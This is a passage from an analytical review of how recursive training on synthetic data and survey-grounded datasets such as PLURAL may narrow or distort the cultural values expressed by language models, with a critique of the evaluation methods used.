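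When the two groups are far apart, A's share $a$ approaches $q$. Falahati and colleagues interpret this as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard game-theory notion of a fair compromise. Each side's gain is measured from the outcome in which the other side gets everything. A gains in proportion to $a$ and B in proportion to $1-a$, and the weighted product $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$ is highest at $a=q$. The fairness of the compromise therefore depends on the developer's choice of $q$.

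### Replies that suit both sides a little

The condition that other outputs lose probability may also fail for values. Many replies are neither secular nor religious. For example, a reply to a mourner can mention both faith and time, and the secular and religious criteria may both rate it fairly well.

Suppose half the replies are secular and half are religious, and each kind has a weight of 2 under the criterion that favours it and 1 under the other. The average weight is 1.5. If a balanced reply has a weight of 1.7 under both criteria, its share grows by about 13% in the first round, and it eventually replaces both other kinds. Falahati and colleagues treat such replies as an additional group to include in the analysis. In their simulation with points on a plane, the two clusters merged into a compromise when the criteria's ideal points were less than about 2 units apart.

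This outcome would suit a developer who wants one answer that covers the range of reasonable views, but not one who wants the model to give religious users wholeheartedly religious replies, because the training data would no longer contain such replies.

### A value the generator almost never expresses

Selection works by multiplication, so a value that starts at zero stays at zero. For a value that is merely rare, what matters is whether its share grows or shrinks at first. In the doubling example, A's criterion roughly halves the share of a very rare B, and B's criterion roughly doubles it. The average factor is

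$$\tfrac12 q+2(1-q)=2-\tfrac32 q$$

This is above 1 only if $q$ is below two-thirds. If the developer uses A's criterion more often than that, B dies out when it starts from a small share. Even if the developer uses both criteria equally often, B needs 12 rounds to grow from 1% to 10%.

These figures are for very large candidate sets. A set of four contains a very rare reply about four times as often as a single draw does, so even a judge that always picks that reply can raise its share at most fourfold in one round. B's criterion picks the reply over three secular ones with probability 2/5, and A's criterion picks it with probability 1/7. The factors are then 1.6 and 0.57, instead of 2 and 0.5. If the two criteria are used equally, B grows by only 9% per round, and it dies out if A's criterion is used for more than 58% of selections.

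About 85% of ordinary sets of four candidates contain no traditional reply, so careful selection is a poor substitute for better candidates. Negatively correlated sampling helps by raising the share of sets that contain one. Survey grounding can add a value from outside the training loop, since a respondent's answer does not depend on how often the generator expresses that value. A language model also rarely gives any reply a probability of exactly zero, so a suitable prompt may still recover a value that has vanished from the data.

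### Testing the theory on pictures, lengths and safety

In their clearest test, Falahati and colleagues took an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and retrained it for 25 rounds using criteria that each favoured one class, such as airplanes. When two criteria were used equally, the entropy of the classes was 1.10, the same as for three equally common classes. With a 60:40 split, it was 0.79. With a 70:30 split, it was 0.04, so more than 99% of the pictures probably belonged to one class.

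So a criterion used for 30% of the selections barely kept its class from disappearing. The theory predicts a share near 30% when preferences are strong, so this result looks more like the doubling example. It is less encouraging for a minority value than the paper's title suggests.

The text experiments are less closely related to values. In one, a small GPT-2 model went through 20 rounds of training on generated text selected by two criteria, each rewarding a different text length. The further apart the target lengths were, the more varied the output lengths remained. But texts that match neither target can also add variety, so this does not establish that two separate groups of texts survived, one near each target. Selected texts were also added to a growing pool, which protects variety by itself.

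In the other, Qwen-2.5-1.5B generated 500 texts per round for 30 rounds and was trained on those selected for helpfulness, safety, or both equally. Selecting only for helpfulness reduced safety, and selecting only for safety reduced helpfulness. Selecting for both kept both at competitive levels and preserved more varied wording. The share of distinct word pairs stayed near 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 with one criterion.

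However, a single reply can be both helpful and safe, whereas the theorem concerns outputs that meet only one of the two criteria. A better test for pluralistic alignment would use judges who disagree about religion or family duty and count how many replies of each kind remain.

### Social bias over five rounds

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured social bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 short biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and had it write new ones for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

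The bias score measures the gap between how often the model identifies the right profession for men and how often it does so for women. The researchers took the difference between the two rates for each profession, then averaged the squares of these differences.

| Round | Continued biographies, same model throughout | Whole biographies, same model throughout | Continued biographies, model reset each round |
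|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before ordinary quality measures worsen much. The continued biographies partly support this. Bias rose in the first round while the score on MMLU, a broad exam, hardly changed. But the largest rise came in round four, by which time the exam score had already dropped from 42% to 34%. The model also got better at predicting its training text, but this is weak evidence that its quality held up, because the researchers measured it on each round's own data, which may have become more predictable.

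With whole biographies, the bias score rose and then returned almost to its starting point. By then the model scored at chance on the exam, so the gap may have closed because the model had become worse at recognising everyone's profession. When the researchers reset the model each round, most of the rise came from the first round of synthetic data.

The direction of the changes is more informative than the totals. Some existing stereotypes about professions grew stronger, with nursing becoming more female and professorships more male. A similar process could strengthen the link between old age and tradition in synthetic personas, but this experiment used one very small model and did not measure values.

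### Which rare things disappear first

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied only changes in language. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds, with 50,000 passages in each round. Every round started from the original model, so any change had to come from the data.

When 50 grammatical constructions were divided into four groups by frequency, the rarest group kept 32% of its original variety in Llama's output and the most common kept 88%. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%, as rare forms such as "wrung" were replaced by forms such as "wringed". Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared earlier than basic sentence patterns.

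Rare values may plausibly also disappear first, but the loss of rare grammatical constructions does not necessarily mean the loss of rare values. A model can express religious consolation in simple grammar, and it can stop using rhetorical questions without any change in the values it expresses.

Guo and colleagues also tested selection. When they kept the 70% of passages that scored best on tasks such as question answering, the systematic relation between form and meaning survived. Keeping a random 70% did no better than keeping everything. Filtering for quality may therefore preserve the language's structure, but it still applies a single criterion. If the judge rates secular advice as slightly clearer, the filter could narrow the values in the data.

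Their framework comes from research on how languages change as one generation learns from another. In an idealised chain of learners, what they pass on gradually approaches the assumptions each learner began with, whatever the first data looked like. If each round of training moved a model's values a tenth of the remaining distance back to its defaults, about 35% of the initial difference would be left after ten rounds. Values could then drift towards the generator's defaults without any judge selecting for them, which is close to what the recycling view predicts.

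### Political lean, the closest measure to values

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, came closest to measuring values. Most of their experiments had 20 rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on a pool of human-written and generated text, then added new text of both kinds to the pool.

For political lean, they used tweets by United States senators and varied the share of left-wing tweets in the human data. A Llama model judged the lean of the output. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing data both produced output closer to neutral after repeated training. Moderately left-wing data produced output further to the left, and moderately right-wing data ended up on the left.

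A pull towards a default slightly left of centre would explain most of this pattern, though the experiment does not test that explanation. Neutral tweets became more common, strongly partisan ones became rarer, and mildly partisan ones held steady. In the persona conversations, by contrast, moderates disappeared. A developer who checked only the average would see the extreme datasets becoming more balanced and might miss that the strongest views on both sides were becoming rarer.

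Kovač and colleagues also studied which properties of the human text affect drift. They divided Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, one with an eighth of the new text synthetic and the other with a quarter. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more quality and more variety of meaning. Clusters of higher-quality text lost less of both, and clusters that covered more varied meanings lost less quality. These are correlations, but the significant effects were mostly in the same direction across datasets.

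On one set of tweets, output barely changed when a sixteenth of the new text was synthetic. Losses grew with the synthetic share and levelled off when it reached about half. When a model trained on several kinds of text at once, the properties of one kind hardly affected drift in the others, with only 3 of 21 significant effects crossing between kinds. Human encyclopedia articles might therefore do little to protect the values in generated advice, and a developer may need human writing about the same kinds of problems.

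None of these experiments used surveys to track values over several rounds. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) has a useful control, a model trained repeatedly on human-written data, but tracks medical content and wording. There may be no published study yet that trains a model on synthetic preference data, has it write the next dataset, and asks it the World Values Survey's questions after each round. For now, the claim that repeated training narrows values is based on theory and these related results.

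### The loop through people

Generated text can also affect the next model by influencing what people write. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish this social loop from the technical one, in which developers retrain a model on its own output. The social loop operates even without such retraining, and people decide at every step what to keep, edit or reject. It also affects the use of human data as a remedy for model collapse, since that data protects variety only if it stays different from what models write.

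In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indian and American participants wrote about subjects chosen to bring out cultural practices and values, some with suggestions from a model as they typed and others without. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and raised the Americans' productivity more than the Indians'. A developer who collected the Indian participants' text would record it as human writing from India, and the researchers warn that such text could become training data for later models.

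This was a single writing session, and a Westernised description of a festival doesn't mean the writer's values have changed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured people's values directly. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others, such as whether to take a better job in another city. After each dilemma, participants completed a standard values questionnaire.

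For the middle dilemma, three-quarters of the participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed text that the same models had helped write. Compared with these readers, people who had a conversation moved 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale towards putting personal priorities over social ones. Most of the change came from self-enhancement values such as achievement and power. Participants' concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms.

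The difference was close to zero by the next dilemma. The researchers did not detect participants converging on the same ranking of values, although by then the people who had talked with a model differed less in how sharply they ranked those values. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may explain some of the shift.

A temporary shift is unlikely to change a population's values, but it could still be recorded in a dataset. Participants' advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations, and written advice remains after the shift has faded. In preference datasets such as PRISM, people also score replies while talking with a model, when Rahman and colleagues' results suggest their priorities may have shifted. Nobody has tested whether these scores differ from those the same people would give a day later.

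## What checking generated data against surveys can and cannot show

A developer will notice that values have narrowed, whether in one round of training or over ten, only by comparing the data with a record of what people think, usually a survey. Agarwal and colleagues ran four checks on PLURAL's data, separate from their tests of the trained models, and the dataset scored well on all of them. But a dataset could score just as well on these checks after losing half the differences between the people it represents.

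### Four checks on PLURAL

The five-country classifier was right 78% of the time with the generated data and 89% of the time with the survey answers. The 78% comes from averaging about 50 triplets per respondent. Averaging brings out faint signals, so a reader who saw a single triplet might do much worse. The countries therefore remain distinguishable in the generated data, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how far apart they are.

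Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether people within a country still differed from one another. They measured the distance between every two respondents in a country, once using their survey answers and once using the embeddings of their triplets. These distances have different units, so they divided each one by the average distance in its dataset. They calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which amounts to sorting each set from smallest to largest, pairing them in order, and averaging the gaps. The result was 0.051, or about 5% of the average distance between two respondents.

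This comparison does not measure who differs from whom. If a generator gave every respondent the opposite of their real view, the distances between respondents could stay the same and the score would still look excellent.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for repeated scenarios by grouping respondents with similar demographics and values and comparing the user messages written for them. Of 150,070 pairs, 3.3% had a similarity above 0.75. The researchers justify this cutoff with a pair of messages that scored exactly 0.75. In both, a villager in Zimbabwe whose family depends on them has heard rumours of conflict and asks about being called up to fight. The researchers consider these different scenarios that share a theme, but many readers would call them the same dilemma, so the cutoff seems lenient. The check also covers only the users' messages, so it would not detect generators reusing the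 same few arguments in thousands of responses.

Finally, the researchers read 50 random triplets, ten from each of the five countries, and judged that 49 (98%) were faithful to the survey question and to the direction of the respondent's answers. This is the most direct of the four checks because it compares each triplet with what the person actually said. But with one failure in a sample of only 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. PLURAL draws on 41 groups of questions, so the sample averaged little more than one triplet per group. If the generators had softened the answers in a single group, such as one about gender, the sample would have had a 29% chance of including no triplet from it.

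The reading also covered only the direction of each answer, so it would have missed any exaggeration of its strength.

### Halving every difference

Diversity can shrink without affecting the classifier or the comparison of distances. Suppose five respondents answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and the generator moves each answer halfway towards its default of 6.

| | Survey answers | Generated data |
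|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 3.5, 4, 5, 6, 6.5 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 |
| Average distance between two people | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Largest distance | 6 | 3 |
| Largest distance divided by the average | 1.875 | 1.875 |

The person who was firmly at one end is now near the middle, and the group as a whole has moved a point towards the default. More generally, if the generator moves each position $x_i$ a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to a default $d$, the new position is

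$$g_i=(1-\lambda)\,x_i+\lambda d$$

and the distance between two people becomes

$$|g_i-g_j|=(1-\lambda)\,|x_i-x_j|$$

Every distance shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by the average distance cancels that factor. The two sets of distances are then identical, and the Wasserstein distance between them is zero.

The classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal the shift either. Suppose it separated two countries by assigning everyone below 4 to one and everyone above 4 to the other. After the shift, a cutoff of 5 sorts people the same way, with the same accuracy.

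Dividing by the average also hides exaggeration, because the adjusted distances would be unchanged if a generator doubled every difference. Exaggeration may be the more likely fault in PLURAL, since its prompt requires the generators to take sides. The comparison can still detect uneven changes. Agarwal and colleagues divided by the average over all five countries, so if the generators had flattened only the Indian respondents, India's distances would have looked too small.

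### Returning to the survey's own scale

A developer could catch the shrinkage by placing the generated responses back on the survey's scale. Readers would see the original question and a preferred response, but not the respondent's answer, and estimate which answer the response supports. The developer would then plot these estimates against the recorded answers. In the example, the points lie on the line

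$$g=3+0.5x$$

The slope of 0.5 means that the generator halved the differences. A slope of 1 would mean that it had preserved them, and a steeper slope would mean that it had exaggerated them. The line crosses $g=x$ at 6, which identifies the default.

None of PLURAL's four checks does this. Such a check would have to account for readers who avoid the ends of a scale, because they make any dataset look less varied than it is. The developer could measure that tendency by also having them place texts written by people whose survey answers are known.

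Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a related test for whole countries. It applies to simulated survey answers, but it would work for triplets that readers had placed on the survey's scale. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions and measure how far each country is from that average, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They add this up for the simulated answers and for the real ones:

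$$\text{CDP}=\frac{\text{average divergence in simulated answers}}{\text{average divergence in real answers}}$$

A score below 100% means the simulation understates the differences between countries, and a score above 100% means it exaggerates them. The score changes roughly with the square of the differences, so halving all of them would lower it from 100% to about 25%.

One study tested three kinds of prompt on four open models, using questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. Detailed personas matched each country's real answers most closely in six of eight comparisons, by the usual Jensen-Shannon measure. But they also scored lowest on preservation in every comparison, at 14% to 59%, while prompts that gave only a country scored 184% to 501%. A developer who chose the method with the best match would therefore usually have chosen the one that made countries most alike.

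The flattening may come from these particular personas, since Chae and colleagues drew the personas' attributes from the same list for every country. The preservation score also doesn't measure accuracy. One small model scored 99% on the World Values Survey questions even though its answers for individual countries were far from the real ones. The score could stay the same if two countries swapped places, but the plot of individual answers would show the swap, so the two tests work better together.

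Matching each question separately can also miss how opinions go together. For instance, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared these links in models and people by calculating how strongly every pair of answers correlates. With one combination of settings, a small Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as another Western country's were. But the model's answers correlated with one another much more strongly than people's do. Its pattern of correlations was 1.62 units from the American pattern, while the human populations in the study were only 0.64 to 0.95 units apart.

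PLURAL has an advantage here because each person's triplets start from that person's own answers, which should preserve the real links. The generators may still have added others, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test for this.

### GPT-5 Mini as writer and judge

In the test against GLOBE, GPT-5 Mini scored models that had been trained partly on text it generated. A model that learned how GPT-5 Mini argues for family loyalty may produce the kind of answer that GPT-5 Mini rates as loyal.

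Agarwal and colleagues compared the scores from their judge, GPT-5 Mini, with those from two other models, which largely agreed. But one of these, DeepSeek-v3.2, also wrote part of PLURAL, and the other, GPT-5.2, comes from the same company as GPT-5 Mini. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare the judge's scores with human scores, saying that Karinshak and colleagues had already validated the judging prompt. That validation dates from 2024, before GPT-5 Mini existed.

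Agreement between models would not reveal an error they share, and such an error can distort this test. Suppose a country's managers scored 5 on some dimension and the untrained model's answers should also score 5, but the judge scores everything one point too low. The untrained model gets a 4. If training then moves its answers to a true score of 6, the judge gives them a 5, and the trained model appears to match the country exactly when it has overshot.

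Zhang and colleagues only compared models with each other, so a consistent judge was enough. Here the judge's scores have to match questionnaire scores. The judge's instructions define 4 as neutral between the two ends of a dimension, but a manager who circles 4 on a questionnaire item may mean something else.

A judge from a company whose models wrote none of the data would remove the most obvious overlap, but it could still share those models' defaults. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, particularly on views that may be unfamiliar to the judge. A few hundred answers scored by people in each country would probably be enough to detect a shift of half a point.

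### Another survey and local raters

GLOBE's scores come from middle managers. The European Social Survey, which samples the general public, would be a better match for PLURAL's respondents. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used its 2023–24 round, which has 50,116 respondents aged 15 and over. They preferred it to the World Values Survey partly because models have probably memorised that survey's questions and published results. However, the European Social Survey covers only Europe and Israel, so it can't be used to test a model trained for India or Zimbabwe.

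The human evaluation is a partial check on errors by the judge, GPT-5 Mini. Raters in India and Japan clearly preferred the PLURAL-trained model, which would be surprising if the improvement existed only in the judge's scores. But this test also partly depended on the judge, because the researchers picked the dilemmas on which its scores for the two models differed most.

The raters in India and Brazil were also mostly young men. Agarwal and colleagues tried to limit the effect by relying on the question of which response was more typical of the country.

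Asking raters to judge typicality may favour generated data. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their own values and the values they thought their community held. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. In nearly every case, language models simulating these communities gave answers closer to the perceived community values than to the personal ones. A model can learn a country's reputation from text more easily than its people's private views. Raters who judge typicality may therefore give high ratings to stereotypes that a check should catch.

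### Do answers on a scale predict what gets written?

An easier check is to give a model the survey's multiple-choice questions before and after training. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers predict what a model writes. They gave eight open models two standard questionnaires about ten basic values, such as tradition and security. They then measured the probability each model assigned to various replies to 104 real requests for advice or opinions. Earlier research had linked these replies to values by having people rate how closely each reply matched their own thinking.

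The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. Persona prompts moved the questionnaire answers in the same directions as in real people, but did not move the replies this way. One likely reason is that questionnaire items make it obvious which value they measure. When Song and colleagues reworded items to hide this, the models' answers became less consistent.

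The replies were written in advance, so the experiment measured which reply a model would favour, not what it would write freely. Still, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, also reports that questionnaire results often differ from the values models express in open-ended conversations. A developer shouldn't treat a model's improved answers to the World Values Survey as evidence that its advice has changed.

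How a model is tested can affect the result as much as which model is tested. When Libovický set the Mistral model to always output its most probable next word instead of sampling, the distance between its answers and Americans' average answers rose from 0.022 to 0.188. The largest distance between any two countries in the study was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

PLURAL's main evaluation mostly avoids these problems because it uses written answers to dilemmas. Karinshak and colleagues designed the dilemmas because ChatGPT had responded that it had no values when they asked about them directly.

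People's survey answers are better guides to what they would want to read, but perhaps only slightly. In the data Song and colleagues used, questionnaires helped predict which replies people found close to their own thinking. In a harder test by Yao and colleagues, participants completed a general questionnaire and later ranked the values that mattered in specific situations. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted the order of pairs of these values about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model translated the values people named into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would have pushed the figure towards 50%.

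How much weight people give each value seems to depend heavily on the situation. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices.

This is a problem for survey grounding because a triplet can match a respondent's general answer and still recommend something that the same person would reject in that situation. The problem may be smaller for PLURAL than the 53% suggests, because many of its survey questions are fairly concrete. Asking whether someone would join an unofficial strike is closer to asking about a real decision than asking how much they value security. Researchers could test this by showing triplets to people who had answered the survey and asking which response they prefer.

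Such choices clearly reflect more than people's values. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons PRISM's participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, though people don't always state every reason. Survey answers avoid this problem because there is no writing style to like or dislike.

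### What the surveys leave out

No survey check can detect the loss of a value that the survey never asked about. The joint dataset behind PLURAL combines two surveys to cover more countries, and as a result it has fewer questions than either. None of its questions was designed to find out what a person would want to hear after a death in the family. Communities also differ in which subjects they think reveal their values. Given the same list of topics, participants from Singapore in Yao and colleagues' study chose situations about religion and about politics more often than participants from the other three countries.

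The survey answers are also about four to nine years old as of late 2026, and some were given during the Covid-19 pandemic. A dataset that matched them perfectly would describe what people thought then. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) fairly treats the age of the survey data and doubts about its samples as problems for the whole field, but the data's age still limits this check. If people in a country have since changed their minds about women's work, a generator that reproduced the new opinion would fail.

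Differences between countries in the survey data are themselves hard to interpret. Alemán and Woods (2016), cited by Wightman and colleagues, warned that the World Values Survey's value scales may not measure the same thing everywhere and support meaningful comparisons mainly among rich democracies. Part of the gap between two countries' scores could therefore come from how people understood the questions, and a generator that reproduced the gap would reproduce that measurement error too.

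A national average also hides disagreement within the country. In the four communities Yao and colleagues studied, demographic groups within the same culture differed by an average of 0.306 on the study's measure, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Researchers disagree about how widely this pattern holds, which may be partly because they use different questions. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models' answers with those of individual Europeans. On 45 questions about values and opinions, a person's country usually predicted their agreement with a model at least as well as 15 personal characteristics combined. On 21 more abstract questions about basic values, country mattered much less for most models.

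PLURAL keeps individual answers, which is a strength, but it does not match its 100 respondents per country to the population on religion or region. Wightman and colleagues found that religion divided Europeans more than any other personal characteristic. A sample of 100 might include only one or two members of a small religious minority, or none, and comparing the generated data with that same sample would not reveal the gap.

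### When respondents favour unequal rights

Agarwal and colleagues state that if a respondent says men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, PLURAL will contain triplets that justify this position. It will also contain triplets that defend bribery if a respondent finds bribery acceptable. They did not filter out such answers and leave it to others to decide how to use them. A perfect score for faithfulness to the survey would therefore require some triplets that argue against equal treatment.

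There is a good case for keeping unwelcome answers in the data. A developer who removes them decides which of a country's opinions count, and anyone who later uses the data may not know that this happened. Users can filter the data themselves, but they can't restore answers that have been removed. Removal would also affect some people much more than others. Wightman and colleagues found that models already agree least with Europeans who are poorer, less educated or more religious. They think that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may partly explain the result for religion. Filtering out unwelcome answers on those subjects would mostly remove the views of people whom models already represent badly.

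A model may also need to understand a view to describe it fairly, for instance when a student asks why many people in a country oppose mothers working.

One reason for limits is that a triplet trains a model to recommend acting on an opinion, possibly to the woman who wants the job, whereas a survey answer only records it. The respondent's preference also concerns other people's opportunities, unlike a wish for a religious reply to one's own grief. Many people in the respondent's country, including women, will disagree with it. PLURAL's method also tends to make answers firmer, so mild agreement in an interview could become a confident argument for discrimination.

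Someone still has to set the limits, and people disagree about where they belong. In a study by Ali and colleagues of American and German raters, men rated responses about gender as 18% less toxic than women did. A panel of men might therefore approve triplets that a panel of women would remove. But including more views does not necessarily make a model more harmful. In the same study, training on every rater's judgement reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's.

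Better measurement can't settle how closely a model should match survey answers. Wedgwood and colleagues, who measured that match, explicitly decline to say that a closer one is always better. Wu and Bodhwani separate describing what people believe from choosing how a system should act on those beliefs. For example, a model that estimates public opinion should reproduce the share of people who favour unequal job rights, but a model that gives career advice doesn't have to argue for unequal rights.

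The most defensible approach for a developer is probably to keep the faithful dataset, remove triplets only for a particular use, and publish the rule for removing them. A model trained on the remaining triplets will likely match the survey less well on gender, and the developer should report that difference as deliberate rather than as an error.
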